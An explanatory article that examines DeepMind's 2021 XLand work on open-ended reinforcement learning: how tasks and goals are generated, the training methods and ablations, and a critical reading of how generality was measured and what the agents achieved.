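# DeepMind's XLand agents and the claim that open-ended learning leads to general capability

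## What did DeepMind claim, and what kind of world is XLand?

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world in which small coloured figures play games with cubes, spheres and pyramids. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built it to train and test artificial agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. The laboratory published its results on 27 July 2021. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that agents trained on millions of automatically generated tasks in XLand could then score in XLand games they had never played. They used "open-ended learning" to mean training in which the tasks and objectives keep changing, so that the agent never stops learning.

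The title combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that agents trained this way score in games held out from their training, which can be measured directly. Another is about the cause. Stooke and colleagues write that reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks does not produce such agents, and that the mix has to change as the agent improves.

DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that they have no strict definition of "generally capable". They want agents that fail completely on as few tasks as possible, perform competently on as many as possible, and have broad ability rather than a narrow speciality. In the body of the paper, these criteria apply to tasks inside XLand. The title omits that limit, while the conclusion is more cautious than either, saying only that the results "hint at" the possibility of training agents with general capabilities.

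### One agent per game

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into its next action. In deep RL, the kind DeepMind used, the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's internal numbers. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces deep RL from 2013, when a network learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, to March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

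These successes came one game at a time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used a single algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but that the team trained a separate copy for each. The chess copy overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, but learning Go required another copy that started from random settings. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind's announcement of the XLand paper, describes this need to train again for each game as the limitation the project set out to overcome. It says the agents for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 had the same limitation.

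The usual way of testing agents did little to expose the problem. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that much RL research evaluated a policy in the exact environment where it had trained, and that such policies often failed when the environment changed slightly. A zero-shot test is stricter because the policy faces new situations with no further training.

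That requires many situations, which researchers create by procedural generation, meaning that an algorithm builds the levels. In Procgen, a set of video games from OpenAI, the standard method is to train on 200 generated levels of a game and test on the full range of levels. XLand goes further by generating the goals of its games as well as the places where they happen.

### Terrain, objects and players

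The paper calls a starting layout a "world". It begins as a rectangular grid inside four walls. The generator picks a square, places a tile on it, rules out neighbouring tiles that would not join up, and repeats until the grid is full. Each tile is flat floor at one of six heights, a ramp, or a diagonal piece. The largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playing area. Players can walk up ramps and drop off ledges, but they cannot climb a bare wall.

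The generator adds movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs to this terrain, each coloured black, purple or yellow. A physics engine moves them, so a sphere on a slope will roll. Up to three players take part, one blue, one red and one green, and each carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, after which it reappears where it started.

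An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. At every step the agent receives a first-person colour image of 72 by 96 pixels and a few readings from its simulated body, such as whether it is holding something. It then chooses one of 2,100 combinations of moving, turning, looking up or down, grabbing and using its gadget.

The reward is as simple as it could be: 1 for every step in which the player's goal is satisfied, and 0 otherwise. A player whose goal is to be near a purple sphere, and who reaches it after 100 steps and stays there, collects about 800. Written out, the quantity that training tries to raise is the expected value of

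$$\sum_{t=1}^{900} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes early reward count for more than late reward.

How hard this is depends on the layout. If the player starts beside the purple sphere, standing still is enough. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search and remember which paths it has tried. If the sphere is rolling downhill, the player must intercept or freeze it.

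### From four relations to a goal

Every goal in XLand comes from four physical relations. A relation applied to particular things becomes a predicate, a statement that is either true or false, such as "the purple sphere is near me". The paper's full list has 212 predicates.

| Relation | True when | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| near | two things are within one metre of each other | 54 |
| see | the target is in a player's field of view or, if the "viewer" is an object, nothing blocks the straight line to the target | 74 |
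| on | a player or object touches the top of a floor of a given colour | 66 |
| hold | a player is holding an object with its beam | 18 |

Predicates can refer to nine objects, two players ("me" and "opponent") and the coloured floors. Stooke and colleagues mention five floor colours, but their list names six, and the total of 212 requires six. Slabs appear in no predicate, so they are useful to a player only as building material or obstacles.

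An option joins predicates, or their negations, with AND. A goal joins options with OR, so satisfying any one option is enough. In the tests, a goal has at most three options, each with at most three predicates. A game consists of one goal per player.

Hide and seek needs only one predicate. The seeker's goal is see(me, opponent), and the hider's is not see(opponent, me). Both goals depend on whether the seeker can see the hider, so exactly one player scores at each step, and their rewards add up to 900 over an episode. Nobody programmed chasing or ducking behind a wall, so any such behaviour comes from the players' policies. DeepMind also describes a symmetric version in which each player must see the other without being seen, so two players who stand face to face both get no reward.

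The paper's own example of a goal with two options runs as follows. Either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere. Suppose the player stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere, and the opponent is in view with nothing in its grip. The "hold a purple sphere" option fails, but the other one succeeds, and the reward is 1. If the opponent now slips behind a wall, the reward drops to 0. The player can go after the opponent, or it can fetch a purple sphere, bring it back to the yellow one and ignore the opponent from then on. In symbols, with $\phi_{ij}$ for predicate $j$ of option $i$ (1 if true, 0 if false), the reward is

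$$r = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}$$

The minimum requires every predicate in an option to be true, and the maximum picks out any option that succeeds.

This small grammar can express a surprising range of games. Stooke and colleagues use it to build a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the three options are holding spheres of different colours. A player is rewarded only if the opponent is holding neither the same colour nor the colour that beats it. The researchers also build a one-flag version of capture the flag, in which one player has to get a black cube onto the blue floor and the other has to get it onto the red floor.

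### What the agent is told

The paper's list of inputs shows that players receive their goal as a matrix of numbers, plus codes that identify the predicates, although DeepMind's announcement says they receive "a text description of their goal". The two-option goal above would look like this, where 1 means the predicate must be true, −1 means it must be false, and 0 means it plays no part in the option.

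| | hold(me, purple sphere) | near(me, yellow sphere) | see(me, opponent) | hold(opponent, yellow sphere) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The XLand agent gets its goal as an exact logical formula, written in a code with a fixed vocabulary. It therefore doesn't have to cope with the synonyms, vagueness and unfamiliar words of ordinary language, and its results don't show that it could. The task is still hard, because the network has to connect "near" and "yellow sphere" with patterns of pixels and then with movements.

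The policy does not receive the reward either, which serves only to guide learning during training. An agent therefore has to recognise from the images that it has met its goal, and cannot just move objects around until its score rises. The agent also does not receive the goals of its co-players, the other players in the task, whose policies are separate from its own. Co-players can change what the agent should do. If two players both have the goal of holding a purple or a yellow sphere, and the co-player takes the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow. If the co-player tags on sight, it may be better to hide first, or to tag the co-player before heading for a sphere. The paper therefore defines a task as a world, a game and a particular set of co-players.

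In the original XLand, DeepMind chose to always give the agent its goal, so the agent's uncertainty is about the terrain, the other players and how to achieve that goal. XLand-MiniGrid, a flat grid offshoot from 2024, also builds goals from predicates, with names like AgentNear and AgentHold. But *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent there never receives its goal and must infer it from the objects it sees and from what happens when it acts on them.

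The controls, the form of the observations, the way gadgets work and the physics are the same in every task. Stooke and colleagues kept them fixed because they wanted an environment that is consistent in some respects and varies smoothly in others, so that a small edit to a game or a layout changes the challenge only slightly. Whatever an agent learns about walking, grabbing and rolling spheres in one task also remains true in all the others.

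### How large is the space of tasks?

The paper estimates that there are more than 10<sup>16</sup> possible layouts for worlds of 9 by 9 tiles, and more than 10<sup>37</sup> possible two-player games.

The layout figure is based on a lower bound. Every other tile of the grid forms a 5-by-5 pattern, and each of these 25 tiles can have one of six heights, which gives 6<sup>25</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>, patterns. In a random sample of 200,000 patterns, about 0.07% were fully connected, with a route from every tile to every other. The remaining tiles can always be filled in around such a pattern, so there are at least roughly 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> layouts.

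The number of possible games can be roughly estimated from the 212 predicates used to build goals. Each option combines three predicates, and each predicate can appear as it is or negated. There are about 1.6 million ways to choose the three predicates, and allowing for negation multiplies this by eight, to about 12.5 million options. Choosing three options for a goal gives more than 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, but many of these goals are equivalent to others or impossible to satisfy. Stooke and colleagues allow for duplicates with a stricter count, which assumes that each predicate can be satisfied independently of the rest, and arrive at more than 10<sup>18</sup> distinct goals. Pairing goals to make a game roughly squares the number. Each agent in the final round of training played about 700,000 different games, so almost any game drawn at random will be new to it.

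Some of XLand's games differ only in the colours of their objects. DeepMind notes that colour makes almost no difference to a task's difficulty, and swapping colours within each shape can turn one game into as many as 216 versions. In testing, DeepMind therefore treats recoloured copies as the same game. The number of games is vast even after dividing by 216, so recolouring is not the main issue in judging how new a game is.

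The main issue is that the large numbers count combinations of a small, fixed vocabulary of four relations, nine objects, two players and six floors. Kirk and colleagues use the term systematicity for generalisation by recombining known parts and rules, such as stacking blocks in new arrangements after learning the basics of stacking. Randomly generated XLand games offer this kind of novelty. They are a real test, because a policy that had only memorised its training games would fail them. But the 10<sup>37</sup> games contain far fewer different ideas, and more combinations of the same parts would not add a new one.

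Some simple games fall outside XLand's game space. Because the reward depends only on the current state of the world, no goal can require a player to touch the blue floor first and the orange floor afterwards. No goal can involve one object being heavier than another, because the vocabulary has no such relation. Stooke and colleagues say they could extend the list of relations and predicates, but the 2021 agents trained with the list as it stood.

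## How were the agents trained, and which parts of the training mattered?

DeepMind trained its XLand agents with several learning processes that ran at different speeds. Over seconds, reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's network. Over hours, a filter changed the tasks that each agent practised on, and copies of stronger agents replaced weaker ones. Over days, a new population started from scratch and learned at first by imitating the best agent of the old one. Stooke and colleagues call the whole process open-ended learning. Their claim that it leads to general capability therefore covers several methods at once, and experiments that remove those methods are needed to show which ones mattered.

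### Learning from reward

The agent's network compresses each image into 256 numbers. These go into an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, so the agent can act on a sphere it saw ten seconds ago. The network uses this memory and the goal to compute a probability for each action. It also estimates the discounted reward still to come, called the value.

The algorithm that adjusts the network is V-MPO. It takes a batch of 64 stretches of play, each 80 steps long, and compares the reward that followed each action with what the value estimate had predicted. The difference is the action's advantage, $A$. V-MPO ignores the half of the actions with the lowest advantages and makes the others more likely, each with a weight proportional to

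$$e^{A/\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is a "temperature" that the algorithm tunes as it goes. The lower the temperature, the more the update concentrates on the very best actions. V-MPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update, so that a few lucky episodes don't overturn what the agent has already learned.

V-MPO would work in many environments. The goal-attention module, GOAT for short, is a different matter, because DeepMind designed it around the form of XLand's goals. Since those goals join options with OR, a player who ignores every option but one still collects whatever that option pays, and having more options can never lower the best achievable score. If $V^*(g)$ is the value of playing goal $g$ perfectly and $g_i$ is option $i$ on its own, then

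$$V^*(g) \ge \max_i V^*(g_i)$$

GOAT builds this inequality into the network. The LSTM's memory contains what the agent has seen but not its goal. At every step, GOAT combines that memory with the whole goal, and separately with each option as if it were the only one. Each combination produces an internal state and a value estimate. If an option's estimate is higher than the whole goal's, this suggests the agent is playing badly, since it would do better to pursue that option alone. GOAT then passes the internal state for that option to the policy.

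If the goal is "hold a purple sphere or be near a yellow pyramid", the network might estimate the value of the whole goal at 40. When the pyramid comes into view, the estimate for the second option might jump to 70. GOAT then switches to the second option's state, and the agent heads for the pyramid. (The actual network uses a blend weighted steeply towards the highest estimate rather than a complete switch.) An extra training term pulls the estimate for the whole goal up towards the better option's, so such mismatches should become rarer. In the final agent, on goals with more than one option, the estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as every option's about 90% of the time.

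During training, the network also learned to predict the true state of each predicate in the goal from what the agent had seen. The simulator supplied these true states, which the agent's own senses could not provide. This is easy in XLand because the environment already computes every predicate, but a setting without a fixed list of predicates would need a substitute.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

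Reinforcement learning depends on some actions earning more reward than others. An agent that never scores in a task has no successful actions to repeat, and one that has mastered the task has little left to improve. In a space as large as XLand's, many tasks are too hard or too easy for any given agent to learn much from.

DeepMind had already shaped the pool of tasks before filtering it. Many of the worlds came from an earlier training run in which a single agent had to get near a yellow object. That run started with an open room and repeatedly made small random changes to the layout. It kept a changed world only if the agent scored in at least one of 100 episodes there but in fewer than half of them. As the agent got better at finding its way, the surviving worlds gained longer routes, forks and narrow paths. Randomly assembled goals almost never make a fully competitive game, so DeepMind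 also used a search procedure that edited the goals until the game came close to a chosen level of competition and balance between the players.

From this supply, dynamic task generation picks out the tasks that suit a particular agent at a particular moment. The agent plays ten trial episodes of a candidate task, and so does a control policy that presses the controls at random. The task goes into training only if it passes three tests:

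1. The agent seldom scores high: $\Pr[R_{\text{agent}} > m_s] < m_{\text{solved}}$.
2. The agent usually beats the random policy by a clear margin: $\Pr[R_{\text{agent}} > R_{\text{random}} + m_>] > m_{>\text{cont}}$.
3. The random policy scores badly on average: $\overline{R}_{\text{random}} < m_{\text{cont}}$.

Here $R$ is the return, the total reward from one episode on the scale of 0 to 900, and the $m$'s are adjustable thresholds. Stooke and colleagues illustrate the tests with sample values. With $m_s = 450$ and $m_{\text{solved}} = 0.1$, a single agent episode above 450 is enough to rule a task out. With $m_> = 2$ and $m_{>\text{cont}} = 0.9$, the agent must beat the random policy by more than 2 in all ten episodes. With $m_{\text{cont}} = 5$, the random policy must average less than 5. Some made-up tasks show how the tests work together:

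| Agent's returns | Random policy's returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 60 | 0 to 3 | Accept: the agent has a foothold and much to learn |
| about 600 | 0 to 3 | Reject under test 1: too easy |
| 0 | 0 | Reject under test 2: too hard |
| 100 to 200 | 20 to 60 | Reject under test 3: random play already scores |

The thresholds at the start of DeepMind's run were looser in two respects. The agent needed to beat the random policy by more than 7.5 in only one of the ten episodes, and a task counted as too easy only if the agent scored above 375 in all ten. The listed starting value of 0 for $m_{\text{cont}}$, read literally, would reject every task, since no return is below zero, so the program presumably accepted tasks where the random policy scored zero.

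The tests used a simple rule about scores and no information about rivals, mazes or the number of options. Even so, the mix of tasks changed in all these respects and became more demanding as the agents improved. From the third generation onwards, the accepted tasks had stronger co-players, more competition and fewer options, and they required the agent to change more predicates before it could score.

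### Selection among agents

Thresholds that suit a beginner may hold back a more experienced agent, so DeepMind used population-based training (PBT) to adjust them. PBT trains several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds and therefore its own mix of tasks.

After the first 500 million steps, agents could be replaced every 100 million steps, or roughly every half hour. One agent could replace another only if its game scores were at least as high at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and its combined score was more than 1% higher. (The 10th percentile is the score one-tenth of the way up from the agent's worst game.) The weaker agent then received a copy of the stronger one's network, thresholds and current training tasks. Each threshold had an even chance of a small random change, and so did the learning rate, which controls the size of the network's updates. The agent could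 not receive another copy for 250 million steps.

PBT makes up for a weakness of the task filter. If an agent is good at chasing and poor at building, an endless supply of chasing games could pass the filter's three tests, and the agent would keep improving at chasing without becoming more versatile. PBT judges agents on a separate set of validation tasks that covers many kinds of game, and an agent that neglects some of them scores poorly at the lower percentiles. Agents whose thresholds lead to narrow practice should therefore lose out to agents with broader skills.

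### Five generations

DeepMind repeated this process five times. At the end of each generation, the researchers picked the best agent and started again with new networks. That agent then served as a teacher, joined the pool of co-players, and became part of the standard for measuring later agents.

The teaching method is called distillation. For its first 4 billion steps, the new agent learns from reward and also receives a penalty when its action probabilities differ from the teacher's. At step $t$ the penalty is proportional to

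$$(1 - r_{t-1})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{teacher}}_t \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The factor in front is 0 if the student was scoring at the previous step and 1 if it was not. A student therefore copies the teacher's way of reaching a goal, but is free to find its own way of keeping the reward once it arrives. After 4 billion steps the penalty disappears, and nothing stops the student from overtaking its teacher. Earlier research had found that a new network trained in this way often ends up better than the one it copied.

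The first two generations also had an unusual reward. Ordinary reward gives an untrained agent a reason to be timid. The agent cannot see its reward, so if it happens to be in a rewarding position, moving an object may cost it points without its noticing. DeepMind replaced the ordinary reward with "self reward-play", which pays for any change between scoring and not scoring:

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

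Suppose the goal is to hold a purple sphere. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it picks the sphere up or drops it, and nothing while carrying it. At each change the program also sets the discount factor to zero, so later rewards don't count and the agent only has to reach the next change as fast as it can. In effect, the agent plays against itself, alternately trying to achieve the goal and to undo it.

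This produced agents that could get some reward in almost any task but were not good at getting a lot of it. After two generations, the best agent scored at least once in 91% of the test tasks, but its 10th-percentile score was 23% of the reference level. The remaining three generations used ordinary reward, which an agent gets for holding on to the sphere.

The researchers decided when to make that switch, and at the same point they changed the standard for PBT from the share of tasks with any reward to the percentile scores. The tasks, by contrast, changed automatically in response to the agents.

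### The size of the experiment

Each agent trained on eight TPUv3s, Google's machine-learning processors, at about 50,000 steps per second. DeepMind reports that every agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, which combined 700,000 games with roughly 4,000 worlds. At 900 steps per episode, that is about 220 million episodes, or some 65 per task, and more than 800 years of play at normal speed. At 50,000 steps per second, the final generation alone would have taken around 46 days.

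The headline figure may overstate the training behind the published results. DeepMind's chart of the final generation's progress ends at 152 billion steps. For one analysis, Stooke and colleagues used 13 copies of the final agent, saved 10 billion steps apart.

The paper doesn't give the size of the network or the total amount of computation. Informal outside estimates put the network at about 3.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The layer sizes in the paper's appendix are consistent with this, since the LSTM alone accounts for a little over a million. Even in 2021, this was tiny compared with language models such as GPT-3, which was released in 2020 and had 175 billion parameters.

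The outside estimate for the whole project is 7.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a processor performs. It rests on guesses of 32 agents per generation, 85 days of training, and processors running at a tenth of their top speed. The number of agents could well be too high, because DeepMind's comparison run without PBT used only eight. With eight agents throughout, the total falls to about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The estimate also assumes that a "TPUv3" is a board of four chips. If the term refers to single chips, the total falls to roughly a quarter of that, or 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

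As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* lists models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The first two are DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, and no game-playing model appears after them. This is consistent with XLand using less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but it doesn't distinguish between the higher estimate and the lower ones. XLand was a large experiment for its field, but it probably used less computation than AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go.

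### What happened when DeepMind removed parts of the method

The researchers ran ablations, which are training runs with something removed, to find out what each part of the method contributed. The first set covered the earliest stage of learning, when agents started from scratch with a varied pool of co-players. The researchers measured participation, the share of tasks in which an agent gets any reward. With the full method, participation reached 84% after 16 billion steps. It was substantially lower when they removed dynamic task generation, self reward-play, or only the special discount used in self reward-play. With none of these aids, the agents learned nothing useful.

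The second set resembled the third generation. Agents imitated a teacher for 4 billion of their 20 billion training steps and were compared by their 10th-percentile scores. Replacing PBT with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Also replacing GOAT with a simpler network lowered it by about another 30%. In a separate run, removing only dynamic task generation lowered the score by about 65%.

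To test the effect of generations, DeepMind kept training the fourth generation and compared it with the fifth over the same amount of further training. The fifth did better, both in its best agent and on average, so starting again with a teacher helped more than training the old networks for longer. The fifth generation had fresh networks, a teacher, and a new, stronger co-player to practise against, and the comparison cannot show which of these changes was responsible.

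Dynamic task generation is the part most likely to be essential. In the later runs, removing it did the most damage, and that experiment changed nothing else. The exact percentages are less certain. The shaded bands in DeepMind's plots show the spread between agents within a population, which is weak evidence of how much the results would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment.

The paper's claim that pure reinforcement learning fails on a fixed mix of tasks matches the run with no aids. Removing only the changing tasks made learning much worse, but agents still learned something, first with the help of self reward-play and later with a teacher.

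DeepMind compared its filtered tasks with a fixed mix, the unfiltered supply, which included some tasks that were hopeless for a beginner and others that random play could solve. The filter removes such tasks and raises the difficulty as the agent improves. Only the second effect requires a mix that keeps changing. To separate the two effects, one could collect all the tasks that the filter accepted over a full run, shuffle them, and train a new agent on them. If it did nearly as well, the benefit would come mostly from which tasks were selected, not from their changing order. DeepMind's ablations do not include this comparison.

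None of these experiments varies the number of games or worlds either. An agent that practises on 700,000 games might generalise mainly because of that variety, and the filter might only let it learn from them in a reasonable time. Runs with 700, 7,000 and 70,000 games under the same filter would have shown how much variety matters.

GOAT also complicates the title's claim, because it accounts for a sizeable part of the score in the ablation but is a piece of network design, not a way of changing tasks or objectives. It relies on the form of XLand's goals and on a simulator that can label every predicate. DeepMind ran all these experiments in XLand. They are good evidence that adapting the tasks speeds up learning there, but they don't show how much the same training would achieve with goals in ordinary language, or in an environment where nobody can write the goal as a formula.

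## How was generality measured, and what did the agents achieve?

The 10th-percentile scores in DeepMind's ablations come from a measure that the researchers designed for XLand, where an ordinary average would have been misleading. XLand's tasks differ widely in how much reward they offer. A player that starts next to its purple sphere can collect nearly 900, while 400 may be a good score for a player that has to compete with an equal opponent for a single cube. An average of raw returns therefore gives too much weight to the tasks that offer the most reward. Dividing each return by the highest possible return on that task corrects for this, but the average still hides failures, because an agent that scores zero on a tenth of the tasks can have an excellent average. Judging each agent by its worst task would expose the failures, but if even one task is impossible, every agent scores zero.

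### From returns to percentiles

Nobody knows the best possible return for most XLand games, so Stooke and colleagues estimate it from the agents they already have. For an agent $\pi$ with goal $g$, the normalised score is

$$\frac{\min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}[R_\pi(g, c)]}{\max_{\mu}\, \min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}[R_\mu(g, c)]}$$

Here $R$ is the return, averaged over worlds, and $c$ stands for the co-players and their goals. The minimum is the return with the co-players that are worst for the agent. In the denominator, $\mu$ ranges over mixtures of known agents, where a mixture picks one of its agents at random to play. Mixtures matter in games like rock-paper-scissors, because an opponent can beat any agent that always goes for the same sphere but cannot exploit a random choice among the three. The paper calls the denominator the Nash value, after the game theory equilibrium in which no player gains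 by changing strategy alone.

The researchers then sort an agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and read off every percentile from 0, the worst game, to 50, the median. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 percentiles and strictly better at one or more. Suppose two agents play five games:

| | Lowest | Second | Median | Fourth | Highest | Mean |
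|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Agent A is better by DeepMind's rule, even though agent B has the higher mean. A's two lowest scores are higher than B's, their medians are equal, and the two highest scores don't count. If B's median were 0.6, neither agent would be better than the other.

The rule is designed to favour an agent that is moderately good at every game over one that excels at half of them and fails at the rest, which fits DeepMind's criteria for general capability. However, the formula uses the mean return over worlds for each game, so an agent that plays a game well in open rooms but fails at it in mazes can still get a respectable score for that game.

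### How different were the test tasks from the training tasks?

The main test set has 1,678 pairings of a world with a game. The agent plays each pairing with seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The worlds range from simple rooms to complicated terrain, and the researchers added some with a central island or narrow doorways, which their generator rarely produced. They also spread the games evenly across levels of competition and balance, and across numbers of options and predicates. One co-player never moves, and another acts at random. The other five are agents from earlier in the project that had trained on simpler versions or limited parts of the task space, such as games with a single predicate.

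To keep the test separate from training, the program that generated training tasks rejected any game or world that matched one in the test set, including recoloured copies of the test games. According to the body of the paper, the researchers excluded games and worlds "within a certain distance" of the test set from the validation set, but the appendix it cites for details describes only exact matches.

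This rule allows training goals that closely resemble test goals. If a test goal is to hold a purple sphere near a yellow cube, a training goal can be to hold a purple sphere near a yellow pyramid. The rule also applies to whole games, so an agent can practise the exact goal it will have in the test, as long as its opponent's goal is different in training. For example, the researchers kept hide and seek out of training, but they acknowledge that agents trained with the goal of seeing the other player while that player was trying to do something else. For the seeker, the new element in the test was an opponent whose goal was to stay out of sight.

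A high score on the generated test set therefore shows that the agent can handle new combinations of familiar predicates in new layouts. It is much weaker evidence of how the agent would perform in situations that the training generator could not produce.

### Scores on the generated tasks

The final agent improved greatly on the best agent of the second generation:

| Measure on the test set | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
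|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th-percentile normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

A chart in DeepMind's announcement gives slightly lower final figures, 94% for participation and 110% for the median.

Participation is easy to achieve because it takes only one rewarded step out of 900, less than a fifth of a second of play, so brushing past the right sphere counts. The 10th percentile is more informative, and it rose by far the most. The final agent earned at least 82% of the reference return in about nine games out of ten.

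An agent can score above 100% because the formula divides its result by the best that a reference set of other agents can do. If the final agent were in that set, it could not score above 100%. During training, the researchers added new agents to the set after each generation, but for the published test results they kept it fixed so that they could compare all five generations on the same scale. If the best mixture of older agents secures 250 on some game and the final agent gets 280, its score is 112%, even if a perfect player would get 700.

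The median therefore means that the final agent beat the older agents by 12% or more in about half the games. Neither the median nor the 10th percentile measures how close the agent came to perfect play, since a score of 82% can still be poor if the reference score is poor.

The moving baseline also makes a finding about difficulty harder to interpret. The final agent's normalised scores were higher in games that were more competitive, had more predicates, or required the agent to bring objects together. Stooke and colleagues conclude that their agents improved most in the most challenging parts of the game space. That may be true, but some of the reference agents had trained only on single-predicate games. They were probably weak at complicated ones, and a weak reference raises the normalised score.

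### Were the failed tasks impossible?

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the agent scores in "every one of our humanly solvable evaluation levels". This refers to the generated test set, where participation was 95%. The researchers looked into the tasks on which none of their agents ever scored and found four kinds:

- tasks where the agent has to put the opponent on a particular floor
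- tasks where it has to make the co-player hold an object
- one task where a rare physics bug placed the object out of reach
- one task where a combination of two predicates amounts to putting the co-player on a given floor

They judged all of these to be impossible even for a human and removed them, which left participation at 100%.

The paper reports no human scores for any task. Even without them, tasks that require reaching an inaccessible object or forcing another player to pick something up are clearly impossible. Tasks that require putting an opponent on a floor are less clear. In King of the Hill, a game the researchers designed, the agents managed to push a co-player away from the summit, so players can move each other. Whether they can do so far enough depends on the layout and the co-player. The paper says only that such tasks "can" be impossible.

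The researchers also looked for impossible tasks only among those their agents had failed. Having people attempt those tasks, mixed in with others, would have been a better check. But even if every excluded task were solvable, participation would be 95%, and the missing 5% would matter less than the limits of participation as a measure.

### Tasks designed by people

A set of 42 hand-authored tasks is the best answer to the complaint that the test resembles the training. The researchers designed them to probe particular abilities, and many contain situations that the training generator produced very rarely or not at all. The final agent's average return on these tasks was 585 out of a possible 900. Even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects, so 585 is at least 65% of the best achievable average. This is the most useful overall score in the paper because it doesn't depend on how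 good the older agents were. It still depends on which tasks the researchers chose, and they included some very easy ones, such as Stay Where You Spawn, in which the agent gets full marks for doing nothing.

Other tasks were much more demanding. In capture the flag, the final agent usually brought the opponent's cube home, while the best agent of the fourth generation often got lost on the way back. In Stop Rolling, the agent has to keep a sphere off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, scoring only while it was in the air. The final agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down, often trapping the sphere between the agent's body and a wall for the rest of the episode.

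In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always went for the yellow sphere. The final agent responded by stealing that sphere. This worked, but the agent did not make full use of the rules in its own goal, because it never sought out the purple sphere, which beats yellow.

On six of the 42 tasks, the agent got no reward at all:

| Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | reach a cube that is visible but has no direct route to it |
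| Make Follow Easy | lead a co-player, which follows the agent, to a floor of a given colour |
| Make Follow Hard | do the same with a higher and smaller target floor |
| Sheep Herder | make the other player stand near a set of objects |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | use objects to reach a target on a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | reach an object on the far side of a wide gap |

Participation on the hand-authored tasks was therefore 86%, lower than on the generated ones. Half of these failures involve getting another player to go somewhere. In Make Follow Easy, the agent only has to walk to the right floor and wait for the co-player to catch up. But it doesn't know that the co-player's goal is to be near it, and would have to find out by moving around and watching how the co-player responds. Stooke and colleagues report that the agent does not experiment in this way. It probably had little chance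 to learn to do so in training. Dynamic task generation rejects tasks in which the agent doesn't outscore random play, so an agent that never managed to lead another player would seldom have practised leading.

### One ramp and several missing ones

In one striking episode in the paper, a purple pyramid sits on a raised floor with no ramp to it. The training generator never produced worlds where the agent started cut off like this. The agent first moved around the raised block, then began throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

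This could be tool use, or it could be luck followed by a sensible reaction. The paper allows for both, suggesting that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp or may move objects around when it doesn't know what to do. The agent's estimate of future reward jumped once the slab was in place and the pyramid was in view, so it apparently recognised the opportunity, but that doesn't show that it set out to build a ramp. DeepMind's announcement includes more clips of agents reaching the same pyramid by different means, and concedes that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", though they occur consistently. Neither the paper nor the announcement reports how many attempts failed.

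The agent's failures on related tasks make it less likely that it built ramps deliberately. It failed a hand-authored task that required several ramps to climb several floors. An agent that understood what a ramp was for should have had some success at building a second one, whereas an agent that relied on lucky throws would need to be lucky several times in a row. The gap tasks also suggest trial and error, which works well when mistakes can be undone. The agent scored when the gap was small, but it fell into the larger one and could not get out. Training worlds had no inescapable pits, and the researchers suggest that the agent behaves as if it cannot get trapped.

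In another episode, the agent used trial and error to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, rearranged them several times, and stopped after about 50 seconds, when the arrangement was right. The agent doesn't receive its reward as an input, so it must have had some other way of recognising success.

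An analysis of the network supports this. The researchers grouped 180,000 of its internal states into 900 clusters by similarity. They could tell from the cluster alone whether the agent was in a rewarding position, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Learning to represent this from pixels is an achievement, but not a surprising one, because training had explicitly taught the network to predict whether each predicate in its goal was true.

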